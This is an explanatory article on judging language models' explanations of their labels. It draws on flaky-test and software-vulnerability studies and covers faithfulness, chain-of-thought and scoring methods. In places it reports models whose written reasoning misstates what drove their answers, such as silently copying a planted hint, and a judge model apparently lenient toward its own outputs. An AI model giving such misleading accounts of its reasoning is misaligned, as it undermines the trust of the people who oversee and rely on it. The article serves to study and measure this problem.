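# Plausible but superficial explanations from language models: how to measure and improve them

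## What a model's explanation of its label can get wrong

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting which word is likely to come next, which it has learned to do from a large amount of text. People often use these models to classify. They give the model a case, such as a bug report or a doctor's note, and a list of categories, and the model returns one of the categories as its label. Most models will also give a reason if the user asks, and that text is the model's explanation of its label. Researchers call it a self-explanation when they need to distinguish it from an explanation produced by another method.

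A developer who reads why a model marked a test as unreliable will use that explanation to look for the fault, and an auditor may treat it as evidence of how the model works. But models write fluent explanations whether or not the reasons they give are good. An explanation can name the wrong cause, be so general that it would fit many other cases, or name a real cause of the test's unreliability that played no part in the model's choice of label.

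### Before the label, after it, or in the input itself

A model can write its reason before or after its label, and the order matters. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives each order as a pair of steps. In predict-then-explain, the model draws a label ŷ from the input x and then writes an explanation z with both in view:

ŷ ∼ p(ŷ | x), then z ∼ p(z | x, ŷ)

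The sign ∼ means "drawn from" and the bar means "given". Nothing in z can have influenced the label, because the label came first. Explain-then-predict turns this round:

z ∼ p(z | x), then ŷ ∼ p(ŷ | x, z)

When a model explains before it labels, the explanation is one of the inputs to the label. Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, works this way, although researchers introduced it mainly to get better answers. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) tested 62 models on three classification datasets, with the explanation either before or after the label. The models tended to give their labels with more confidence when they explained first.

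Some explanations highlight input words instead of using sentences. A highlighting method gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a score for its importance to the label, for instance by deleting the token and measuring how much the model's output changes. Another way is to ask the model which words mattered. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) counts the answer as a self-explanation, and gives the example of a model that picks out "boring" as the word behind a negative label for a film review. It also counts counterfactual statements, in which the model describes a change to the input that would have changed the label. Highlights are easier to measure than free text, as Siegel and colleagues point out, but they reveal less about how the model reached its decision. They can also mark only what is in the input, which is a problem in the next example.

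### A test that fails at random

A flaky test is an automated software test that passes on some runs and fails on others even though the code hasn't changed. Finding such tests by running them is slow. In *Detecting Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025) ran one test suite 10,000 times across 23 releases. Having a language model read the developers' problem reports takes far fewer resources.

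*Automating Detection and Root-Cause Analysis of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (Sivaloganathan, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) uses one such report, issue #5217 in Qiskit, as an illustration. Qiskit is IBM's open-source toolkit for programming quantum computers. The issue concerns `test_append_circuit`, which checks that Qiskit can append one quantum circuit to another. The test gets its circuits by calling `random_circuit` with the number of qubits and layers of operations to use, but without a seed, the number that determines which sequence a pseudo-random generator produces. `random_circuit` then picks a seed at random, so each run works on different circuits and the test occasionally fails. Qiskit's developers fixed the test in pull request #5599 by adding `seed=4200` to both calls. The known cause is therefore the missing seed, and the test's logic is sound.

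Suppose that a model reads the report and the code, has to choose between "flaky" and "not flaky", and answers "flaky". Here are three explanations it might give, all invented:

- The symptom explanation: "The test is flaky because it passes on some runs and fails on others, with no change to the code."
- The timing explanation: "The test is flaky because it checks the combined circuit before the append operation has finished, so on a slow machine the check comes too early."
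- The seed explanation: "The test is flaky because it calls `random_circuit` without a fixed seed, so each run builds different circuits and the check fails on some of them."

The timing explanation is the dangerous one because an experienced developer will find it easy to believe. Sivaloganathan and colleagues note that concurrency and asynchronous waiting are the leading causes of flakiness in ordinary software, so such a developer has seen this fault many times. A highlighting method could mark the word `random_circuit` but not the seed, because the seed is missing.

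### Four separate questions

Anyone judging a model's label and explanation needs to check whether the label is right, whether the stated cause is right, whether that cause is specific to this case, and whether it led the model to choose the label.

| Invented explanation | Label right? | Stated cause right? | Specific? | What moved the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Yes | It states none | No | The text cannot settle it |
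| Timing | Yes | No | Yes | The text cannot settle it |
| Seed | Yes | Yes | Yes | The text cannot settle it |

The label is correct but the timing explanation gives the wrong cause, a combination this report calls a mismatch. The error is harmful because the explanation describes a specific operation and order of events that a developer could check. The developer adds a short delay to the test, sees it pass a few dozen times, and closes the issue without fixing the actual cause.

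A model could also, in principle, identify the right cause and still give the wrong label. For example, it could notice the missing seed but answer "not flaky" on the ground that a test of random circuits ought to vary. Or the model could write that "something in the test is random", which is true of every test with an unseeded generator and doesn't identify a line to edit. The symptom explanation is accurate but even less informative, since it only repeats the definition of a flaky test.

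The last column needs more care. If the report's title had contained the word "flaky", a model might have chosen its label from that word alone, then read the code, found the missing seed, and written the seed explanation. The label, the cause and the level of detail would all be right, but the explanation would be wrong about why the model chose that label. If a log in the report had mentioned a timeout and a model had relied on it, the model's timing explanation would be wrong about the test but accurate about the model. A developer repairing Qiskit would want the seed explanation, while an auditor who wanted to know what the model responds to would learn more from the timing one.

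Standard measures evaluate the label over many cases. Precision is the share of reports labelled "flaky" that really are flaky. Recall is the share of flaky reports that the model labels "flaky". F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. Kappa is the agreement between two raters corrected for chance, (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

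If 50 of 100 reports are flaky and a model labels 40 "flaky", 36 of them correctly, its precision is 0.90, its recall 0.72 and its F1 0.80. It agrees with the true labels on 82 reports, compared with 50 expected by chance, so kappa is 0.64. These figures would be the same if the model attached the timing explanation to all 40.

### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two properties that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an explanation can be persuasive whether or not the model is correct and whether or not the explanation is faithful. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) applied both terms to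 self-explanations, defining a plausible explanation as one that coheres with human reasoning and understanding. They argued that training on human text and human feedback makes models good at producing such explanations. They also warned that the demand for friendly interfaces may increase plausibility at the expense of faithfulness, though they did not measure this effect.

Jacovi and Goldberg argued that measures of faithfulness must not rely on human judgement of the explanation. If people could tell by reading whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also ruled out human-provided correct answers, because these reflect what the model *should* have done, and a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one. In the Qiskit case, comparing the seed explanation with the repair shows that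 the model found the cause of the failures, but not that it used that cause to pick its label.

An explanation can help users even if it is inaccurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model did.

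Plausibility and faithfulness don't measure whether the seed was actually missing. The timing explanation is plausible and might be faithful, but the developer who follows it still wastes an afternoon. Evaluators therefore need to check separately whether the stated cause is correct.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes-or-no property. They reasoned that an explanation simplifies, so some input will always expose a gap between it and the model's reasoning. They proposed asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to use for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. Researchers still dispute whether anyone can test even that. Sun calls it an open validation problem, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers more hopeful evidence.

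### Reasoning that the label depends on

An explanation written after the label can describe the decision but cannot have contributed to it. An explanation written first may or may not have contributed, because explain-then-predict lets the model use the explanation when it predicts the label but does not force it to.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set four conditions for written reasoning to count as a faithful explanation. Each step must be causally relevant, so a step fails if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. The conclusion must causally depend on the reasoning. The reasoning must be complete, disclosing all the critical causes but not necessarily every internal computation. Finally, it should be sound by ordinary standards of logic, though they apply this condition less strictly because a model can reason badly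 and report that reasoning accurately.

Their running example is the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A model correctly calculates the hypotenuse as 13 and the perimeter as 30. If the prompt includes a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, the model may copy that sum into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning the hint. The written steps look like a derivation, but the answer came from the hint. In the opposite failure, a model miscalculates the hypotenuse as 16 but later adds 13 and gets the correct perimeter, which a reader following the written steps would not get.

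In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five models on four yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. When they replaced the model's reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most a fifth of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. On most of the tasks, they could also predict the final answer from the model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning. The exception was logical deduction, where the answer was harder to predict in advance and reasoning raised the accuracy of one model, Gemma 2 9B, from 65% to 90%.

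So for easier labels, the written reasons may have little effect on the answer. But mistaken reasoning can still mislead a model, even on a task where it hardly needs to reason. Cox and colleagues tested models on spotting anachronisms, where reasoning added little to accuracy. When they substituted reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed its answer more than half the time. These models were small, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, but Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) also found decisions made before the reasoning in models built for reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, they report that they could sometimes detect a model's choice to use an external tool before it had produced any reasoning text.

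If a model's answer changes when its reasoning changes, that is better evidence that the model relies on the reasoning than if the answer stays the same, but it does not prove that the reasoning is a full account. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) caution in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* that the model may rely both on its written steps and on other computation that it doesn't write down.

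### Sarkar's argument, and its limits

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, goes further and argues that a model's explanation of its output is just another output, with no grounding in the mechanism that produced the first. The model writes the explanation by predicting one token after another, as it did for the original output. A true explanation of the mechanism would refer to the training data, parameters or activations that produced that output. If the model has no access to this information while it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect it. In Sarkar's view, asking for reasons in the same prompt as the answer may improve the answer, but the explanation still has no grounding in the mechanism. Sarkar proposes calling such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside what they are supposed to explain.

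Experiments can test whether a model can draw on its own internal states. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to describe their own internal procedures did so more accurately than other models trained to describe them, including more capable ones. The ability was not always present beforehand and had to come from extra training, so Sarkar may well be right about off-the-shelf models. Other evidence is less favorable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a finding that models predict their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their word choice is, no better than they predict that of other models. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that a model can have an advantage in explaining its own internals but attributes it to architecture, because the model already works in its own internal representations, whereas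 an outside model has to translate them. That counts against calling the ability introspection, but the advantage remains, and it is what matters to someone who needs accurate explanations.

The argument also applies less to reasons written before the label, because that text is then part of the input from which the model computes the label. The reasoning may still be incomplete or have no effect on the label, as the triangle shows, but no general argument about second runs can establish either.

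*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) raises a different objection, that critics of this kind equate explaining with tracing a mechanism. People cannot trace their own brain processes either, yet they still explain themselves in terms of the subject at hand. Sarkar grants much of this. Someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does, and a description of the network's activations would only distract them. Sarkar thinks exoplanations are useful for prompting people to think critically about an output, as long as the system does not present them as a view of its own workings.

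Lastly, the argument leaves open whether the stated cause is correct. An explanation can be true even if it is an output like any other, and its reliability depends on the evidence available to the model when it writes. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. When they tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, it replied that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases. That answer rested on no more evidence than the first. For issue #5217, the evidence is in the input, which contains two calls to `random_circuit`, neither with a seed. A model that writes its explanation after the label can still use those lines to name the cause correctly, even if it chose the label for some other reason.

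## Scoring the stated cause against a known cause

The wording of the timing explanation for issue #5217 doesn't show that it is wrong, but a reader who has seen pull request #5599 can reject it at once, because the fix added seeds and did not change the timing. An evaluator can make the same comparison over many cases if the cause of each is already known.

### How to run the comparison

The best evidence for the cause of a fault is the change that fixed it, together with the developers' discussion of that change. The evaluator should write the cause down in a sentence before reading any model's answer, because a fluent wrong answer can change how a person interprets the fix. The model must not see the fix or anything people wrote after it.

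The model then gives its label in one field and a single cause in another. In free text, it could list five possible causes, and a generous grader would give it credit if one of them was right. The evaluator compares the stated cause with the known cause, using rules fixed in advance, and records a match or a mismatch. A case with the right label but the wrong cause counts as a failure.

It also helps to include the repaired version of each case, because a model that answers "flaky" every time will get all the flaky tests right and only the repaired ones wrong.

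### Ten models on 114 vulnerabilities

The fullest test of this procedure comes from software security. Public databases list thousands of vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit, often with a link to the patch that fixed each one. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) merged three collections of these records and had GPT-5 combine the official description, the patch and the developers' discussions into a short account of each root cause. Two of the researchers reviewed the 94 cases with thin or contradictory evidence by hand and discarded 80, which left 4,998 vulnerabilities with a documented cause.

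To check GPT-5's accounts, the two researchers picked 100 of the clear cases at random and worked out the causes themselves without seeing what GPT-5 had written. Their causes matched GPT-5's in all 100. These cases and the 14 resolved by hand became the test set of 114 vulnerabilities, each with a vulnerable and a patched version, for a total of 228 pieces of code.

Ten models, ranging from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, assessed every piece of code under each of two prompts. Each of the 4,560 answers contained a verdict and a separate root-cause field. GPT-5, which was not one of the ten, then acted as the judge model and compared each stated cause with the documented one.

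An answer was a match if it gave the same root cause, even in different words or by a different chain of reasoning. It was a mismatch if it blamed something else, pointed to the wrong variable, function, path or check, or left out an essential causal link. Generic explanations with no footing in the code also counted as mismatches, although they are a different fault from naming the wrong cause. Lu and colleagues then rebuilt the usual counts of hits and misses:

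| Code | Model's verdict | Stated cause | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Match | True positive |
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Mismatch | False negative |
| Vulnerable | Safe | Not needed | False negative |
| Patched | Safe | Not needed | True negative |
| Patched | Vulnerable | Mismatch | False positive |
| Patched | Vulnerable | Match | True negative |

The scoring in the last row is generous. When a model flags patched code but either recognizes the repair or objects to something other than the flaw the patch removed, Lu and colleagues count the result as understanding rather than a false alarm. A developer would still have to deal with the alarm.

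Models gave a mismatched cause in 725 of their 2,394 correct verdicts, or 30.3%. Small, old models don't fully explain this, since Grok-4 alone had a rate of 30.5% under the plainer prompt. The 2,394 verdicts must include patched functions that models correctly called safe, because only 2,280 of the answers concerned vulnerable code. The 30.3% figure is therefore not the share of *detected* vulnerabilities with a wrong cause, which was far higher for some models. Under the plainer prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable functions but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%. Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had F1 scores of around 60–65% for the verdict alone, and between about 29% and 50% when the cause also had to be right.

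In one answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a C function vulnerable but blamed the wrong call. The function copied a network address with `strncpy`, which copies up to a set number of characters, and later assembled its output with `sprintf`, which writes text without checking how much room there is. The flaw was in the `strncpy` call, which could read past the end of the data. The model blamed `sprintf` and praised the use of `strncpy` as "good practice". Its explanation is easy to believe because `sprintf` has a bad reputation among C programmers. A developer who followed it would probably rewrite the `sprintf` line and leave the flaw in place.

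Lu and colleagues also read through a sample of answers to see how the reasoning failed, and sorted the failures into 12 modes under four headings:

- **Focus:** the model examines code that has nothing to do with the flaw.
- **Code comprehension:** it misreads how data moves, which branches run, what happens inside a function, or what happens between functions.
- **Logic:** it ignores counter-evidence, takes a surface feature for the cause, starts from a false premise, or contradicts itself.
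- **Generation:** it invents code that does not exist, builds far-fetched attacks from weak clues, or pads the answer with boilerplate.

Comprehension and logic errors were the most common in every model. Invention errors were rarer, so checking that every variable and function named in an explanation exists would miss most of these failures. The errors also tended to occur together. For instance, a model might misjudge which branch runs and then base an unsupported causal claim on that mistake.

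### Can the judge model be trusted?

All these figures depend on GPT-5 labelling answers correctly as matches or mismatches. To check those labels, Lu and colleagues hand-coded 400 answers, 200 that GPT-5 had labelled matches and 200 mismatches. They coded 40 together to settle their guidelines, coded the other 360 independently (agreement was 0.85 by kappa), and then resolved their disagreements. GPT-5 was wrong on 9% of its mismatches and 1.5% of its matches, judged by the final human labels.

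The judge therefore tended to be too strict. If the same error rates held among the correct verdicts, about 65 of the 725 mismatches would really be matches, and about 25 of the 1,669 matches would really be mismatches. The corrected share of mismatches would be roughly 28.6%, so the judge's errors barely change the result.

That validation does not extend to other judges or other tasks. *CLExEval* (2026) gave four judge models clinical answers that human reviewers had failed. GPT-4o-mini passed 48% of them, and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model, passed all of them.

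A judge also needs the known cause. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that keeps using memory after releasing it. An outdated comment suggests that an earlier call, `cache_remove`, releases the memory, but that call only deletes an index entry. The model gave the right verdict but put the fault on the wrong line because it relied on the comment. A judge model that read the code and the explanation also relied on the comment and passed the answer.

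### What a wrong cause does to recall

Suppose a model examines 100 vulnerable functions and flags 80 of them, for a recall of 0.80. An evaluator compares the stated causes with the patches and finds that 24 of the 80 are wrong. If only the 56 correctly explained vulnerabilities count, recall falls to 0.56.

Suppose the model also raises 20 false alarms on the 100 patched functions. Its ordinary precision is 80/(80 + 20), or 0.80. Under the rules in the table, the 24 mismatches count as false negatives, so the precision formula leaves them out and gives 56/(56 + 20), or 0.74. But the developers still received 100 alarms, and only 56 of them identified the real fault. An evaluator who cares about wasted repair work should also report that fraction, 0.56.

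Real results can be worse than the invented ones. *DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, on 100 vulnerabilities in Python projects and their patched versions. An explanation failed if it described a plausible vulnerability other than the documented one. With a helper model to search the rest of the project's code, DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 80 of the 100 vulnerable functions but explained only 36 of them correctly, so requiring a correct explanation lowered its recall from 0.80 to 0.36.

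When the same model saw only the function, it flagged 39 vulnerabilities and explained 23 correctly. The extra code increased the number of good explanations but lowered their share of the detections from 59% to 45%. Sun and Meng think the share fell because the additional detections were harder cases. Across the three models, with and without the extra code, between 26% and 55% of the detected vulnerabilities had a faulty explanation. GPT-4.1 judged the explanations, and on a sample of 50 cases it agreed with each of two security researchers at least as well as the researchers agreed with each other.

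### A study that found almost no wrong causes

Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*. They had a person grade 986 explanations for correctness on a scale of 0 to 2. The explanations came from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini. A score of 2 required the right vulnerability type, location and root cause. In total, 928 explanations (94%) scored 2, 21 scored 1 and 37 scored 0.

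The choice of code probably doesn't explain the gap, because Lira and colleagues took all of theirs from ReposVul, one of the three collections that Lu and colleagues merged. The task differed in that Lira and colleagues tested only vulnerable functions. This can raise detection scores, since a model that flags every function makes no errors, but it doesn't affect whether the cause a model states is correct.

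The choice of which explanations to grade may matter more. Given only the function, GPT-4.1 Mini missed 24% of the vulnerable functions. An explanation of why a vulnerable function is safe should score 0, but only 17 of the model's 251 graded explanations (7%) scored 0. Either the sample over-represented functions that the model had flagged as vulnerable, or the grading was lenient.

Better models could explain part of the difference, since these four are newer than most of the ten in the earlier test. But they are also their makers' cheaper versions, and more capable models have done worse in other tests. In Sun and Meng's test, GPT-5.2 gave faulty explanations for 26% to 32% of its detections. Hu and colleagues had two security experts grade the answers of four recent models, including GPT-5.6, on 64 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. All the flaws involved using memory after its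 release. The models' verdicts were right 46% to 60% of the time, but the models identified that kind of flaw in only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions. Because people graded these answers, harsh judge models can't explain the poor results.

The remaining explanation for the difference is how the grader applied the scale used by Lira and colleagues. As written, the scale is about as demanding as the match rule, and only 6% of the explanations fail even if every score below 2 counts as a failure. The grader's reference for each case was the database record, which gave the vulnerability type, the affected lines and a description of the patch. Lu and colleagues rejected the official descriptions as too brief for judging reasoning and wrote their own causal explanations instead. A grader can check the type and line numbers against a database record, but has less information for checking the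 stated cause. There was also only one grader, so it is unknown how often a second would have agreed.

The gap therefore probably comes mostly from differences in scoring, and perhaps in the choice of sample, and partly from newer models. Confirming this would require grading the same set of answers under both schemes. Until then, the higher error rates deserve more weight, because in each case two people either did the grading or supplied grades to check the judge against.

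Models are likely to give wrong causes for right labels most often when the label is coarse, as with the two-way choice "flaky or not flaky". A model that must choose between "vulnerable" and "safe" can easily be right by luck. A medical diagnosis is a much more detailed claim, so it is harder to get right for a bad reason. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten models' diagnoses and clinical reasoning over 3,033 combinations of case and model, and found a rank correlation of 0.85 between the two scores (1 would mean an identical ordering).

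### Scores that count shared words

Comparing causes by hand is slow, so researchers often measure text similarity automatically. ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the series has *k* words and the texts have *m* and *n* words, a common form of the score is 2*k*/(*m* + *n*).

In an invented example based on the flaky test, the reference is "the test fails on some runs because random_circuit has no seed", which has 11 words. A wrong answer, "the test fails on some runs because the check starts too early", has 12 words and shares the first seven, so its word-overlap score is 14/23, or 0.61. A correct answer, "each call to random_circuit draws a new seed", has eight words and shares two, so it scores 4/19, or 0.21. The wrong answer scores nearly three times as high because it repeats the reference's description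 of the symptom.

In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in real data. They collected 950 incident reports from five cloud services, including Microsoft Azure and GitHub, and removed any sentence that revealed the cause. Models then had to propose a cause from the title and a summary. In one incident, customers of Google's cloud services could not attach files to support requests for five and a half hours. The documented cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, the system that spreads traffic over many servers. The model's proposed cause was a failure of the file-upload function, probably in "the backend service, API, or database". This answer scored well, although it restates the symptom and adds a guess.

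Tran and colleagues point out that engineers tend to write root causes in the form "A due to B", where A is the visible consequence and B is the cause. The summary already contains A, so a model can copy A, miss B and still share much of the reference's wording.

Measures of meaning don't remove the problem. On BERTScore, which compares words by how a language model represents them, the three models that Tran and colleagues examined most closely averaged between 79 and 82 out of 100 on each of the five services. When annotators read 375 of the same models' proposed causes, they accepted 99 (26.4%) and judged only seven of those to be precise. The models had little information to work with, so these results are a poor guide to their ability, but they show that models can average about 80 on BERTScore even when annotators reject about three-quarters of their proposed causes.

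The documented cause can lack detail, because companies choose what to disclose. After a Gmail delay in April 2022, for example, Google reported only that a configuration change had "adversely affected how Gmail manages traffic", which is too vague for a grader to check a detailed explanation against.

### When two experts disagree

Human graders avoid the word-overlap trap but can differ widely in strictness. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, built a system of several language-model agents to diagnose software faults in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. For each of 12 past incidents it proposed three causes. Two engineers from the team that develops the driving software rated every proposal against the known fix. They worked separately and used the same five-point scale:

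| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Same defect and same mechanism |
| 4 | Same defect, but the mechanism is incomplete or partly wrong |
| 3 | A real contributing factor or the right subsystem, but not the defect |
| 2 | A plausible but wrong defect, or the symptom restated as its own cause |
| 1 | Unrelated to the failure |

A score of 4 or more meant that the engineer accepted the cause. One engineer accepted at least one proposal in 9 of the 12 incidents, and the other did so in 4. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa that accounts for how far apart two scores are, was 0.33.

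The stricter of the two engineers accepted nothing that the other had rejected, and scored about half a point lower on average. In one incident, a truck stopped because its trailer was leaning too far, and after a remote restart it finished tipping its load with the lean unchanged. The system's explanation was that the restart had created a new safety check, which briefly reported a safe angle before it began working properly. One engineer gave this explanation a 4 and the other a 3, a difference that determined whether the incident counted as solved.

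The judge models also disagreed, with GPT-5.6 Terra accepting a cause in 5 incidents and Claude Sonnet 5 in 9. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted causes in the same 9 incidents as the more lenient engineer, but it and the engineer gave identical scores to only 28% of the proposed causes. Claude Sonnet 5 had also generated the causes it was judging, so its leniency may partly reflect a bias toward its own output.

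A more objective substitute is to check whether the explanation points to the code that the fix changed. In three incidents, the system named a correct file or module, but neither engineer accepted any of its explanations. In another, where the fix was spread over 17 files, it named none of the right code, yet both engineers accepted its main explanation. Location is worth recording, but it only measures whether the explanation points to the right place, not whether it correctly says why the fault happened.

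Twelve incidents from one company are too few to show how often experts disagree this badly. The vulnerability researchers agreed much more closely, with kappas of 0.84 and 0.85, perhaps partly because they only had to choose between right and wrong. Labelling some cases together first, as Lu and colleagues did, should also help. But an evaluator with a single grader can't tell whether other experts would agree. Seegers and colleagues note that a study with one expert would have reported either 9 or 4, with no sign that the other number was possible. At least two people should therefore grade a shared sample, and the report should give each person's total.

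### A correct cause may not be the model's reason

Even a perfect comparison of the two causes doesn't show how the model chose its label. A model could label a report based on the word "flaky" in its title, then find the missing seed, and still score a match. Lu and colleagues have some evidence that a model can name the correct cause without having fully based its verdict on it. They took 100 small test programs with known flaws and rewrote them without changing what they did, for instance by renaming variables and inserting code that never runs. The lines that caused each flaw stayed the same. Under the plainer prompt, the ten models' average F1 for getting both verdict and cause right fell from about 53% to 27%. The models had evidently relied partly on features unrelated to the flaw, even though many of their original explanations named the right cause.

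## Detecting explanations that say too little

A superficial explanation fits other cases about as well as the one it is meant to explain, so an evaluator needs only some other cases to detect it. This is easier than checking whether the stated cause is the real one, which requires someone to have already found the real cause.

### Three forms of the fault

Superficial explanations of a label take three forms, shown here with invented examples for issue #5217:

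- **Restating the label:** "The test is flaky because its results are unreliable." This swaps the label for a synonym.
- **Restating the symptom:** "The test is flaky because `test_append_circuit` sometimes fails on code that passed earlier." The test's name makes this look specific, but whoever filed the report already knew all of it.
- **Giving a reason that fits any case with that label:** "The test is flaky because it depends on something it doesn't control." This is true of nearly every flaky test.

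The last form is the hardest to spot because it offers a kind of cause. Restating the symptom isn't always a mistake. Intermittent failures are good evidence that a test is flaky, so they can justify calling it flaky, even though they don't help anyone fix it.

### The swap test

In a swap test, a person or another model has to work out which case an explanation belongs to.

1. Collect cases that the model gave the same label. If the labels differ, the reader can match on the label alone.
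2. In the explanations, replace the names of tests, files and functions with neutral words such as "a function". Otherwise a copied name gives the match away.
3. Show the reader one explanation and four cases, one of which is its own, and ask which case it explains.
4. Repeat with a fresh set of cases for each explanation, and compare the share of correct answers with the 25% expected from guessing.

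Suppose that issue #5217 appears beside three invented reports. One is about a test that waits two seconds for a server to reply, another about a test that needs a file left behind by an earlier test, and the third about a test that compares two rounded numbers too strictly. With the name masked, the seed explanation reads "it calls a function without a fixed seed, so each run builds different circuits", which fits only #5217. The symptom explanation fits all four reports, so the reader has to guess and will be right a quarter of the time. The timing explanation passes the test despite being wrong, because it also leads the reader to #5217, the only report that mentions appending circuits.

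The comparison cases determine how hard the test is. If all four reports involved random circuits but only one lacked a seed, the explanation "the test uses random circuits" would no longer be enough to identify that report.

Asking the reader to pair four explanations with four cases saves time, but it lets the reader match generic explanations by elimination. If two of the four are specific, the reader matches those and then has an even chance of matching the other two correctly, for an average of three correct out of four. If each explanation instead gets a separate question with four cases to choose from, the average is 2.5.

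The sample also needs to be large enough that guessing is unlikely to produce a good score. On 40 questions, guessing gives 10 correct answers on average, and it gives 16 or more less than one time in 30. Including some explanations by the developers who fixed the tests is a useful check, because if readers can't match those, the cases are probably too alike.

In a related experiment, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) found that swapping explanations between the worked examples in a prompt usually lowered the model's accuracy. On some datasets the loss was small, and in one setting accuracy rose slightly. Even an explanation of the wrong case can contain useful hints about the task, so a swap test should ask readers to identify the case being explained as well as predict its label.

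### The leakage test

An explanation leaks if a reader can tell the label from the explanation alone. To see whether it contains anything else, an evaluator deletes the label and every paraphrase of it, then gives a reader the case and the remaining text. If the reader predicts the label no better than from the case alone, the remaining text doesn't help predict it.

The symptom explanation only defines "flaky", so nothing remains of it. The seed explanation still has the call, the missing seed and the changing circuits. The generic reason "it depends on something it doesn't control" also remains, and might even help a reader guess "flaky". The leakage test therefore catches restatements, but a swap test is needed to catch a reason that fits every case.

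Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, turned the idea into a score, known as LAS. They trained a small language model, T5, as an observer that tries to predict another model's label. (Researchers also use such predictions to test faithfulness, which is a separate question.) For an input x, an explanation e and the model's label ŷ, the gain from the explanation is

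gain = 1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x]

where 1[...] is 1 if the observer predicts ŷ from the items after the bar, and 0 if it doesn't. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer predicts ŷ from e alone. LAS averages the gain separately over the n₁ leaking and n₀ non-leaking explanations, then gives the two groups equal weight:

LAS₁ = (1/n₁) Σ gain over leaking explanations

LAS₀ = (1/n₀) Σ gain over non-leaking explanations

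LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. In those 90 cases, the explanations raise the observer's correct predictions from 70 to 88, an accuracy gain of 0.20. In the other ten, correct predictions fall from seven to six, a change of −0.10. Accuracy across all 100 cases rises by 0.17, but LAS, the mean of the two groups' changes, is only 0.05.

A good explanation often points to the answer, so Hase and colleagues stress that leakage is not a fault in itself. They estimate that human explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time on common-sense questions and 97% of the time on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The weakness of LAS is that an explanation in the leaking group can still raise the score when it only restates the answer. One question asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, with "exhaustion" among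 the choices. The explanation "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted" got the highest possible score for a single case.

### Measuring new information

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each explanation with a deliberately empty one. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the empty version is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They train one model, g′, to predict the label y from the empty sentence b, and another, g, to predict it from b and the explanation r together. The score is

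REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

If g′ gives the label a probability of 0.4 and g gives it 0.8, REV is log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. A score near zero means the explanation adds nothing to the empty sentence, and a negative score means it doesn't support the label. Human explanations averaged 0.79 on one set of common-sense questions but only 0.08 on the sentence task, where most followed a template such as "A implies B".

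REV doesn't measure correctness. Chen and colleagues applied it to the reasoning of two older models, GPT-3 and LaMDA. The average scores were close, at 0.92 for GPT-3 and 0.99 for LaMDA, even though GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%.

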